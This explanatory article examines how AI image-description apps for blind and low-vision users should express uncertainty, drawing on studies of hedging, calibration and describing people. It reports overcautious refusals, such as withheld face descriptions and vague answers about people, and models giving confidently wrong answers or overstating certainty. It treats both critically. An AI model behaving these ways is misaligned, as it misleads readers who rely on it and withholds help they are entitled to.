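OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the possible outcomes when a model is uncertain. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

The order is sensible, but the order alone is not enough for a model to decide whether to guess, because the model has to choose before it knows which outcome it will get. It also needs to know how much better or worse each outcome is than the others. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 9, 0, −2 and −5. A hedged guess is then better than no answer if its chance of being right is above 18%, and an unhedged guess is better still above 75%. If the last two outcomes are worth −100 and −150 instead, the order is the same but the thresholds rise to 92% and 98%.

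OpenAI adds to the ranking by asking models to be more cautious and state uncertainty more plainly when an error could cause serious harm. As a rule of thumb, a model should mention its uncertainty whenever that would or should change what the user does. The ranking does not include broad descriptions, but OpenAI recommends something similar for numbers. If asked how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, a model may answer "over 100" but not "127."

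One of OpenAI's examples is almost the same as the case of the medicine bottle. A user sends a blurry picture of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI counts it as a violation to reply "I can't answer that," or to begin with "It looks like ibuprofen" and go on to explain what ibuprofen does. The approved reply admits that the label is hard to make out and asks the user for the name of the medication.

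Rejecting the guess fits the rule for high stakes, but the approved reply depends on the user being able to see. A blind person who could name the medication might not have needed to send the picture. OpenAI's next example, in which glare hides a printed page, works better. The model asks the user to adjust the page or read it aloud, and a request to adjust the pill bottle would suit a blind user.

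OpenAI classes this guidance as a "guideline," its lowest level of authority, which makes it a default that other instructions can override. So a user who asks how deep the snow is and says a guess will do has good reason to expect one.

The wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update removed outdated guidance written for models that do not reason before answering and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits." OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a larger revision on October 29, which reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

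Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with an earlier version and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI has therefore probably not reversed its guidance on uncertainty, but it may have changed or removed the five-step ranking or the pill bottle example. Developers should treat both as OpenAI's position in 2025 and check the current text before relying on them.

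Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. An approach based on character would presumably leave more of the decision about the jar to the model's judgment. That could help in cases the rules don't cover, but it would make the app's behavior harder for a user to predict. Both companies' documents describe intended behavior, so finding out what their models actually do requires testing them with real photos.

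### Always guessing, or describing only what is visible

Some people would prefer a simple policy in which the app doesn't weigh these things, but always gives its best guess and marks it as a guess. Part of the argument is that respecting adults means letting them decide what to do with an uncertain answer. The software developer who wanted to decide for himself whether to trust a caption took this view.

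An uncertain guess is also useful in practice because the reader often has information the app lacks. Suppose the app gives a 60% chance of pasta sauce and a 25% chance of salsa. If the person knows there is no salsa in the house, the chance of pasta sauce rises to 60 out of 75, or 80%. An app that gave no guess because 60% was too low would have withheld the information that let the person work this out.

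But the policy needs reliable labels, and models have been poor at supplying them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that language models in public use at the time tended not to express uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When prompted to state their confidence, the models did so, but an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The study put text questions to older models, so the figure is weak evidence about a current app. Still, a guess without its label reads as fact. And if an app attaches "possibly" to everything, including printed labels it has read perfectly, readers can't tell which descriptions are guesses.

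The person's own knowledge also helps less with medicines. Someone who owns only two bottles can combine a guess with what they know, but someone sorting through a relative's medicine cabinet has no such knowledge.

The opposite policy is to describe only what is visible and leave inferences to the reader. The app would report a glass jar, a metal lid, red contents and a label with a large letter P. Readers would not mistake this for knowledge of what is inside, and they could compare the details with what they remember buying, even when a guess would have been wrong. For a medicine bottle, a few legible letters may be more useful than a guess at the full name, since a pharmacist can work with "the label starts with I-B" and will not be misled by a wrong ending.

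A policy of describing only what is visible is hard to apply because "visible" has no clear boundary. Seeing a jar involves recognizing a shape, and a model can be wrong about the color as well as the contents. The policy also leaves the reader to identify the object, which is the hardest part. A sighted person who hears about a wide jar of chunky red food may think of pasta sauce at once, because they have seen hundreds of such jars. A person who has been blind since birth may know exactly how pasta sauce smells and pours but have no reason to connect it with that description. Adding "possibly pasta sauce" gives that reader a visual association that the list of visible details leaves out.

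## How to word a guess

Suppose the app offers a guess about the jar. It could say "There's a 60% chance that's pasta sauce" or "There's a 40% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's pasta sauce." The odds are the same, but the second sentence puts the possible mistake first. After watching blind Twitter users explain away wrong captions, MacLeod and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a change like this makes people more skeptical.

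### Stressing the chance of error

The experiment took place online, with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users in the United States. Each person went through ten tweets, hearing the author, the text and a computer-generated caption for the attached picture. The researchers warned everyone that the captions came from an algorithm and might be wrong. They also assigned each person at random to one of four ways of stating the software's confidence. For a picture of a cat, these were:

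| | Chance of being right (positive framing) | Chance of being wrong (negative framing) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | "There's an 80% chance that's…" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…" |
| Words | "I'm really confident…" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but…" |

Four captions suited their tweets, four clashed with them and two fell in between. All four clashing captions were at least partly wrong. One described a man on a skateboard in Hillary Clinton's tweet, and another described a horse in a green field in an ESPN tweet about an alligator interrupting a round of golf.

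Negative framing lowered trust in the clashing captions to an average of 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 for positive framing. People also found those captions less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). For captions that suited their tweets, trust did not differ, and negative framing made them seem slightly more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). There was no significant difference between numbers and words. The wording also did not change people's overall trust in the captions, which averaged 3.9 out of 5 even though they had just heard several wrong ones.

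These effects are small. The difference in trust has an effect size (r) of 0.17, so the framing accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. The tests also seem to treat the 400 ratings of clashing captions as independent, although 100 people gave four each. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

The verbal versions weren't quite equivalent. When the software's confidence was 25% or lower, the positive version began "I'm only sort of confident" and the negative one "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is." The second is a much stronger warning, which could explain some of the effect. Above 85%, the negative version was "There's no way I'm wrong." Some participants heard this about the horse because the software was 98% confident in that caption, and changing the framing can't correct a confidence score that is too high.

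The captions came from Microsoft's 2016 software, whose mistakes were often bizarre enough to clash with the tweet. But one caption that suited its tweet was also wrong. It described two otters as a bear swimming, under a tweet asking for wildlife photos. Negative framing did not lower trust in the captions that suited their tweets. Calling a jar of salsa "pasta sauce" is the same kind of mistake, because either could easily be in a kitchen. MacLeod and colleagues recommend negative framing, which adds only a few words, but an app can't rely on it to expose a plausible error.

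### Putting the hedge on the right answers

Choosing which answers to hedge may matter more than choosing how to word the hedge. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and an AI sees 24 patterned pieces. The person describes a piece, and the AI picks one, places it and reports back. In the recorded games, the person could not see the board. The AI often repeated the person's description, so the person could not tell from its report which of several similar pieces it had chosen.

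The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people, who took the place of the person giving instructions. For each placement, they rated how likely it was to be right and how confident the AI sounded. They then chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions:

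| Version | What people saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 85.5 |
| Described | The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 85.7 |
| Hedged | The description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 58.5 |
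| Self-hedged | The description, plus a hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% | 56.6 |
| Visible board | The original message, with the board in view | 65% | 30% | 83.3 |

With the generic message, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones. The precise description contained no words of doubt, yet it cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. People knew which piece they had asked for, so they could notice when the description didn't match.

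Hedging the incorrect placements cut acceptance by another 21 points, which made people about as good at catching errors as those who could see the board. But the researchers used the answer key to decide where the hedges went, and a real app has no answer key. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, most of the benefit disappeared. Of those hedges, 69% fell on incorrect placements, but about 64% of all placements were incorrect, so random hedging would have done almost as well. People also accepted only 49% of the correct placements that were hedged, compared with 87% when the same placements had no hedge, although this comparison rests on only 13 placements.

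Kim and colleagues may have run into the same problem in an earlier experiment on replies that began "I'm not sure, but…". *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that this wording reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Poelitz and colleagues describe the result as lower acceptance with no gain in accuracy. Both accounts can be true if people rejected right answers along with wrong ones.

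The puzzle study is a good reason to describe visible details alongside a guess, but its percentages don't predict how BLV readers would respond. Its participants were UK adults who reported no visual impairment, and their choices had no consequences. They also knew what the right piece looked like. Someone looking for the pasta sauce they bought last week is in a similar position, because they can feel whether the jar is wide and has a metal lid, but someone who has picked up an unfamiliar jar has nothing to compare the description with.

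### Too few hedges and too many

Poelitz and colleagues also asked how smooth the interaction had seemed. The generic version, whose users accepted the most wrong placements, scored highest at 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.29 for the hedged version and 3.00 for the visible board.

An app that hedges honestly can therefore look worse than one that is confidently wrong. Blind and low-vision raters in Huh and colleagues' study reacted to uncertainty in a similar way. Nahar and colleagues measured their participants' need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. Participants with a stronger need gave lower ratings to systems that refused questions and were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Refusals are not hedges, but the result suggests that the users who most dislike words like "probably" may also need them most.

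The opposite mistake is to hedge everything. Suppose someone asks the app about 100 products. It reads 80 labels correctly and guesses at the other 20, getting 8 wrong. If it says "possibly" only when guessing, 8 of the 20 answers with that word are wrong, compared with 8 of 100 if it says "possibly" every time. A listener who checks ten of those 100 answers will most likely find one mistake or none, and then has good reason to stop paying attention to the word. Neither MacLeod and colleagues nor Poelitz and colleagues followed people long enough to measure how quickly this happens.

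*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a score that penalizes a model both for sounding sure when it is unsure and for hedging when it is confident. A model scores 1 if its wording always matches its confidence and 0 if it never does. A model that states everything firmly, or hedges at random, scores 0.5. By the same logic, a model that says "possibly" every time would also score 0.5.

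### Whether models hedge when they are unsure

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The shortened question resembles a photo with an unreadable label, because the model lacks a detail it needs. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the shortened questions. Of the 471 answers they gave to the rest, 52% were wrong, and only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

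Across both versions, the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. These figures slightly understate how often the models hedged, because the raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements. Answers without a hedge were still wrong 40% of the time, and the wording was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 56%).

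Telling a model to hedge can help. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on human ratings to convert hedged sentences into confidence percentages, then compared those percentages with accuracy. On a set of hard factual questions, the confidence conveyed by Claude Sonnet 4's wording differed from its accuracy by an average of 54 percentage points. An instruction to hedge when uncertain reduced the gap to 20 points. With the same instruction, GPT-5's gap was still 47 points, so developers can't assume that the instruction will be enough.

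There is less evidence from pictures, and it mostly concerns numerical confidence, but it is no more encouraging. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus remained overconfident as noise, blur and compression got worse. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that VLMs' stated confidence changed little even when their reasoning included doubts. A model could therefore reason that the label is hard to read and still report high confidence in "pasta sauce."

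In *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025), two models described charts, including for a blind reader, and neither mentioned any uncertainty by default. Claude discussed some points as if they were certain, and said it was not confident about them only when questioned later.

One remedy is to separate the confidence estimate from the wording. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues train a model to score its confidence in each sentence (*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, 2026). The score should match how consistently the model answers across repeated runs. A second model then rewrites the text with hedges that suit the scores, and a developer can change the style of the hedges without repeating the training. On qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, human judges preferred these hedges to those of the strongest rival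 method in an average of 96% of comparisons.

"This is a jar of pasta sauce" combines a near-certainty (the jar) with a guess (the sauce). Scoring by sentence would apply one hedge to both, so the app should put the two claims in separate sentences. If a model calls the salsa "pasta sauce" in every run, that wrong claim could also score high and get no hedge.

### What people take "likely" and "possible" to mean

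Even a well-placed hedge can mislead if the listener understands the word differently than intended. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions of probability, then compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

The biggest difference was over "possible," which people put at about 37 out of 100 on average and models at about 51. The human average combines two readings, since some people take the word to mean barely above zero and others about fifty-fifty. People also don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites. Their averages for the two words add up to 85 rather than 100, while the models' add up to about 96.

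"Possibly pasta sauce" may therefore make a guess with a 60% chance of being right sound less likely than it is. "Probably" suits it better, which leaves "possibly" for less likely guesses, such as salsa at 25%.

Individual readers differ more than the averages suggest. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably convey 30% confidence to one person and 70% to another. They collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences and kept only the 12,762 that fell within one standard deviation of their most careful raters' average for each level of confidence. Careless workers gave some of the discarded ratings, but probably not all of them.

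How people read a hedge also depends on their language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to give a range for each hedge instead of a single number. The ranges averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. The study kept only seven to ten raters per language, and GPT-5 mini wrote the hedges, so some of the differences may come from the phrases themselves. Even so, a team that translates its app should check how local readers understand its word for "probably."

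A percentage would be less vague than a verbal hedge, and *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* looks at percentages along with source labels. But in multiple-choice tests of 23 open models, Terranova and colleagues found that the models' percentages matched their accuracy less well than their verbal hedges did.

### Rewriting a description of the jar

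An overcautious model might describe the jar like this:

> This image appears to show what might be a jar of pasta sauce, possibly on a kitchen counter.

The sentence hedges everything, so a listener can't tell which part is in doubt. In fact the jar and the counter are plain to see, and only the contents are uncertain, because the label is a blur. The first step is to state the visible facts without any hedge:

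> A glass jar with a metal lid and red contents, on a kitchen counter.

These details give the person something to compare with the jar in their hand. The guess comes next, and it applies only to the contents:

> A glass jar with a metal lid, on a kitchen counter. The red contents are probably pasta sauce.

"Probably" should come before the name, as in "probably pasta sauce." People often cut off an app's speech once they have heard what they need, so they may miss a hedge that comes after the name.

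The description then needs a reason:

> The label is too blurry to read, so I'm going by the color and texture.

This explains why the app is unsure and what the guess is based on. A listener who knows that salsa is also red and chunky can work out how the guess might be wrong, or the app can mention salsa as another possibility. The reason given for being unsure has to be true, or the listener may take the same useless picture again.

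Last comes whatever would settle the question, which for a blurred label is usually a better photo. The full version is:

> A glass jar with a metal lid is on a kitchen counter. The red contents are probably pasta sauce, but could be salsa. The label is too blurry to read, so I'm going by the color and texture. Holding the phone still for another photo may make the label readable.

This is 48 words long, and the original was 18. The extra detail may be welcome for a picture that somebody else took, but a person who is holding the jar and has asked what it is already knows about the glass and the lid. For them, the app could say:

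> Red contents, probably pasta sauce. The label is too blurry to read. Try another photo.

The short version keeps the visible fact, the hedge, the reason and the next step in 15 words. It omits the possibility of salsa, which matters if the person dislikes salsa or is allergic to an ingredient in it. Neither version has been tested with BLV readers, so a team should try both and record what people do when the jar turns out to hold salsa. If a second photo shows the label clearly, the app should drop "probably" and say "The label reads pasta sauce," so that the listener can tell a guess from a reading.

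## Describing people, and pictures open to interpretation

A better photo, or a taste, can settle what is in a jar. But no photo can settle whether the person holding it is a woman, because a camera records how people look and not how they identify. There is also no way to check what the dark shape in the middle of an abstract painting really is. A high confidence score is therefore not a good enough reason for an app to state a guess about the person's gender or the shape as fact.

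### Names, identities and visible details

Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, discuss a photo of a person with a short mohawk and a face mask walking down a street, one hand on a cane. They suggest that for readers who know the person well, the description could be just a name, "Leila." For others, it could begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person," which is how the person prefers to be described. A describer who does not know this could write "a person with darker skin" and then describe the hair, clothes and cane.

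These descriptions need different evidence. To give the name, an app has to recognize the face or find the name in nearby text. Race, gender and disability depend partly on things a picture doesn't show. One person interviewed by Bennett and colleagues pointed out that two people who look the same may differ in all three. The mohawk and the cane are in the picture, so the app only has to recognize them.

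Emotion and age raise a similar problem. Describing a smiling person as "happy" is a guess about their state of mind. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook's automatic alt text could include "smiling" but not "happy," and "baby" but not "young." The company considered the omitted words too dependent on context.

### What readers want to know about people

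In the study by Stangl and colleagues, at least one participant wanted descriptions to give gender for five of the seven kinds of website or document covered, and the same was true of race. Other wishes depended on the setting. For dating sites, which none of them had used, participants mentioned hair, body type and tattoos. For an employer's site, one wanted to know whether the board members were "a bunch of white guys," and another whether the staff looked miserable.

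They disagreed about whether and when a description should mention race. Some wanted it mentioned when the picture accompanied a story about social justice or culture. Others wanted the same information a sighted person would have, whatever the topic. Still others doubted that anyone could judge race accurately from a picture.

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also people of color, non-binary or transgender. They relied on image descriptions and were also likely to be described wrongly themselves. Nineteen knew of times when others had misrepresented them, usually by getting their race or gender wrong. All 25 wanted describers to use a person's own words where possible, for instance by asking or checking a profile. Twenty-four thought that when the describer can't find out, concrete visual details such as skin tone are more appropriate than identity labels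 such as race.

Some people who broadly agreed still had doubts or wanted exceptions. A few non-binary and transgender participants wanted describers to assume their gender correctly, because that would affirm it. Some worried that calling skin "light" or "dark" encourages prejudice based on its shade. One man asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has no color perception. Two participants thought that a sighted describer who has made an assumption about someone's identity should share it, because not doing so withholds information from blind people.

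Leaving identity out can also cause trouble. One participant got into an argument online with an activist, who told him he was behaving like a typical man talking to a woman. He hadn't known she was a woman. Nineteen participants said information about appearance was especially important when the conversation was about identity.

The researchers recruited through activist groups, so their participants were probably more comfortable discussing identity than most blind people are. The figure of 24 out of 25 is therefore a poor estimate of what BLV readers in general prefer, but better evidence of what people want when an app might misdescribe them.

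### Access for the reader, harm to the person shown

The rule for deciding whether to guess at the jar was based only on what the reader gains or loses. A wrong guess about someone in a picture can also hurt that person, who did not ask for the description.

Hanley and colleagues compare how Facebook and two museums handled this conflict. The general rule at the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York is that "if you are able to see something it should be shared" with people who cannot. The museum asks describers to mention skin tone and allows them to state gender when it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable." It asks for a physical description even when the describer can name the subject, as with a portrait of Michelle Obama.

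Facebook was more worried about mislabeling people. It started with the 200 concepts annotators most often picked out in its users' photos, then removed 103, including every word for gender. For a few sensitive concepts that remained, it required confidence as high as 98%.

A high threshold helps less than it seems to. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people in an app's photos are non-binary, and that the app can answer only "man" or "woman." If it is right about everyone else, it is 98% accurate but wrong about every non-binary person. For example, one person Bennett and colleagues interviewed, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI app on several selfies. It sometimes described a 35-year-old woman and sometimes a 50-year-old man.

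Hanley and colleagues argue that a describer should consider whether a detail is accurate, whether a picture can show that category at all, and whether the detail matters in context. A wheelchair is plainly visible, and software can probably recognize one reliably, but mentioning it may draw attention to a disability that has nothing to do with why someone posted the picture.

Describing only visible features avoids some of these problems and lets readers draw their own conclusions in private, as sighted people do. But the describer still chooses the features, and a short description gives each one extra weight. A reader who hears only "person, red nail polish" may well conclude that the person is a woman, so the description implies a gender without stating it.

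Visible details are still the better default, because the reader can tell what a conclusion is based on. If the reader asks whether the person in the picture is a man or a woman, the app could reply that many people would assume a woman from the long hair and the dress. That answers the question without claiming to know the person's gender. Some people would object even to this, because it repeats an assumption about them that they often have to correct.

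The people most exposed to such mistakes disagreed about whether AI should describe race, gender and disability. Six of the 25 wanted companies to release these descriptions and keep improving them. "I favor something rather than nothing," one of them said. Nine wanted companies to deal with the risk of bias first, and ten doubted that AI should describe these traits at all.

### Rules on naming people and describing faces

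Several AI companies have a firm rule against naming people in images. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, says that Claude cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so. Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* gives the same rule for Nova models. Be My Eyes says that Be My AI can describe pictures with faces in them but does not identify anyone.

For a while, Be My AI sometimes did not describe faces. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) explained that OpenAI's model might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions for privacy reasons. Blind testers objected that this made it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. Be My Eyes agreed, and stressed that the testers were asking for basic descriptions, not names. David Redmond recalls that the descriptions came back just before he went on air to discuss the dispute on a podcast.

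Be My Eyes still does not offer face descriptions in Illinois, where a law on biometric data has led to very expensive lawsuits. The company believes its descriptions are legal there but does not want to risk the whole service. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) also require anyone who intentionally submits a picture of other people to have each person's consent to process their face.

A sighted person can look around a party without asking anyone's permission, so the consent rule puts a burden on blind people that sighted people don't have. But looking at someone doesn't send their face to a company's servers, and the person in the picture has a reasonable interest in whether that happens.

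The case against naming strangers is stronger. A general-purpose model usually can't verify that the person asking is blind, and a tool that can name a friend across the room could also help a stalker. That argument is weaker for public figures. Matt King, an accessibility specialist at Facebook, complained that if everyone else can see that a picture shows Donald Trump, he should be able to know too. By 2021, Facebook had compromised by naming people who had opted in to face recognition. Hanley and colleagues point out that this could make blind users feel they were pressuring their friends to opt in, and that a name helps only if the reader knows who the person is.

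Refusing to describe the user's own face is the hardest refusal to defend, because the person who might be mislabeled is the one asking. Vague answers about other people also frustrate users. The VisionPal user whose app avoided emotion, gender and eye color wanted estimates with caveats. For eye color, at least, there seems to be little reason to withhold an estimate.

When an app does follow a rule against naming people, it should say so, because "I can't identify this person" could also mean that the photo is too dark. A clearer reply would be:

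> I don't name people from their faces. This person has short gray hair and is smiling. The name badge reads "Priya."

Reading a badge is different from recognizing a face, but a model may refuse to do both, so developers should test for this.

### When there may be no right answer

The word "possibly" implies that there is a right answer and that the app may have got it wrong. That makes sense for a jar described as "possibly pasta sauce," but an abstract painting described as "possibly a bird" may have no right answer.

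Audio description is spoken narration of what happens on a screen or stage, and the people who write it disagree about how much to interpret. Some think the narrator should report a raised eyebrow and let listeners decide, like the rest of the audience, whether the character is suspicious, so that the narrator can't mislead them about it. Others think sighted people see a suspicious look at once, without first noticing the eyebrow and working out what it means, so a listener who hears only about the eyebrow has extra work to do while the film continues.

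Cooper Hewitt's guidelines caution that interpretation "is not always preferred" but call for it when it helps people understand what they would be seeing.

A description without any interpretation can miss the point of a picture. In a 2017 exhibit, the artist Lior Zalmanson showed how Facebook's automatic alt text described famous photographs. The alt text for a photograph of President Kennedy's drive through Dallas, moments before his assassination, was "Ten people, car." That description mainly lacks history, which a describer can look up. The mood of a painting is harder to describe because there is nowhere to look it up.

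Leaving out interpretation doesn't make a description neutral either. Bennett and colleagues recount criticism of the audio description for *Black Panther*, which had a white British narrator. The critics were partly concerned about who decides what to mention and leave out. One man they interviewed listens to a film's audio description before showing the film to children so he can talk with them about how it portrays race, gender and disability. He finds some descriptions vague or possibly stereotyped, and usually can't check them.

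Some interpretations are safer than others because most people share them. Online shoppers told Stangl and colleagues that they wanted to know whether clothes were formal, professional, athletic or casual. Calling a tuxedo formal is an interpretation, but few people would disagree with it. Shoppers also asked about the model's body shape, which would help them judge the fit for themselves.

Whether someone looks good is more personal. One participant did not want a third party's opinion on whether a person in a dating photo was "handsome or beautiful." Participants were more open to such opinions from a describer they knew. An opinion is easier to use when you know the describer's taste, and few users know much about an AI's taste. An app can partly make up for this by giving its reasons. "The sleeves end well above your wrists, so the jacket may look too small" is more useful than "It doesn't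 suit you."

When a picture is a joke, the app should be specific about whatever is odd. If a cartoon shows a goldfish walking a cat on a leash, describing it as "an animal on a leash" loses the joke, and a long explanation may spoil it. The app can explain the joke if the reader asks.

AI-generated pictures may show things that don't exist, such as an instrument with a violin's body and a trumpet's bell. The app should describe what such an object resembles and how it differs, instead of guessing what it is. It should do this with any strange object, because it may be unable to detect that a picture is generated. Anthropic warns that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated.

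### A dark shape in a painting

Suppose an abstract painting shows a dark curved shape on a pale blue background. A model describes the painting ten times, calling the shape a bird's wing in six descriptions and a sail in four.

Six answers out of ten would be weak evidence about the contents of the jar. For the painting, 60% is at most an estimate of the share of viewers who would see a wing, and it can't be the chance that the shape really is one. Only a survey of viewers could show whether the estimate is accurate.

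"A bird's wing over the sea" would therefore present one interpretation as the subject of the painting. "An abstract painting" is true but gives the reader almost nothing. It is better to start with what is there:

> A dark curved shape on a pale blue background is broad at the bottom and narrows to a point at the upper right.

This is accurate, but it may not explain why other people keep mentioning birds. The app can add:

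> The shape could suggest a bird's wing or a sail.

"Could suggest" marks this as an interpretation, and offering two interpretations shows that neither is the official answer. The visible details should come first, because a first impression can be hard to put aside. One participant interviewed by Bennett and colleagues called an AI description "our first visual image of the photo," and said that a wrong one takes effort to correct.

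If the sign beside the painting gives the title as *Harbor*, the app should include the title and say that it fits the sail better than the wing. The title is a fact about the painting, but viewers may still see something other than a boat.

How much interpretation to offer depends on why the person is asking. A student who has to write about what the painting suggests to them should get only the visible details at first, because the app's ideas could crowd out their own. Someone whose friends are talking about "the one with the bird" needs to hear about the wing. Other people may enjoy comparing interpretations, including those of several AI models.

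## Giving the reader a way to check a guess

A guess does the least harm when the reader can check it. The owner of a jar can open it to check a guess about what is inside, but there is no similar way to check whether a dark shape in a painting is a wing. Blind people have found ways to check guesses with little help from the apps.

### Checks that people already use

For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they catch an AI app's mistakes. Some relied on touch or sound. One could roughly tell canned beans from corn or tomatoes by shaking the can. Another heard an app call a package "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar," but felt the cellophane and recognized a three-pack of corn on the cob.

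Touch is quick and private, and it gives the reader evidence the camera can't capture. It fails when the possibilities feel alike, as jars of pasta sauce and salsa often do. The reader could tell those two apart by smell, but only after opening the jar.

People also check an answer by acting on it. One participant asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone, dialed it and reached the school counselor instead. That mistake led only to an awkward call, but with medicines this kind of check can come too late. One person in the survey by Garg and colleagues became suspicious only because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy.

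Taking a second photo takes time. In the same survey, 63% of respondents usually needed two or three photos to identify a product. Nearly half spent two to four minutes getting the information they wanted, and another fifth spent five to nine minutes.

A second app can reveal a mistake without correcting it. One of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed photographed a room with two apps, which disagreed about whether an object was a clock or a hat. At least one app was wrong, but the participant couldn't tell which, or whether both were. Another participant noticed that Be My AI had listed a grill's buttons in the wrong order. Seeing AI couldn't help determine the correct order, because it is designed to read text and the buttons were marked with symbols.

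A sighted person can often check a guess, but asking is a social burden. For *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen reader users. Many were reluctant to call a volunteer through an app, partly because the quality of help varies and partly because they would have to start again with a stranger after putting effort into using the AI. One woman asked her mother about colors and her father about cars, which works only when they are free to answer.

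People can check a guess most easily against what they already know. One man's app described a package of mac and cheese as a hot pie, and he caught the error just before he put the package in the microwave.

For a blurred photo in a stranger's post, all of these checks may fail. The reader can't touch the object or take another picture, and a second app or a sighted friend would have only the same blurred image. The app should then present its guess as a guess and not recommend a check the reader can't carry out.

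### Nine descriptions instead of one

An app could do some of the comparing itself. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people who had used AI description tools before. They chose nine pictures likely to cause trouble. Three were of poor quality, three required something models do badly, such as reading numbers off a map, and three called for an opinion, such as whether a shirt matched a pair of pants.

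Each participant heard one of three versions for each picture:

- a single description
- a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- a combined version of the same nine, with one text that merged them ("a marble or glass or wood top") and a summary of where the models agreed, where they disagreed and what only one of them mentioned

Participants had four minutes per picture to point out anything that seemed wrong, speculative or merely an opinion. Every participant used each version for three pictures, so the counts below cover 45 readings per version.

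| | Single description | List of nine | Combined version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Flagged claims that were wrong | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Flagged claims that were speculative | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Flagged claims that were opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Rated reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

False alarms rose from 5 to 13 with the combined version, but their share of all flags fell from 21% to 11%. The benefit was also large for the three poor-quality pictures, where flags rose from 0.93 to 3.53 per picture.

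These figures probably overstate how much better people became at catching errors. Nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one, so participants had more to find, and Chen and colleagues counted the errors people caught but not the ones they missed. The researchers had also asked participants to look for errors, which most people don't do when they listen to descriptions in daily life.

The drop in rated reliability is also hard to interpret, because all nine pictures were difficult and lower trust was a sensible reaction to them. The study didn't test easy pictures, where people who hear "red, crimson or scarlet" about a plainly red shirt might lose trust in a description that was fine.

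Participants liked the comparison. Eleven of the 15 ranked the summary first, ahead of the merged text, the list and the single description. Thirteen found the list too much to process, because a screen reader reads it from start to finish and the listener has to remember where the descriptions differed.

*Audo-Sight* (Bradshaw, Riahi Alam et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach for urgent questions. It combines a fast answer from a small model with a slower one from a larger model, and resolves any conflict before the user hears the result. That suits someone running for a flight, but a cook wouldn't learn that the models disagreed and so wouldn't know to check the jar again.

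### Why a vague description can seem unreliable

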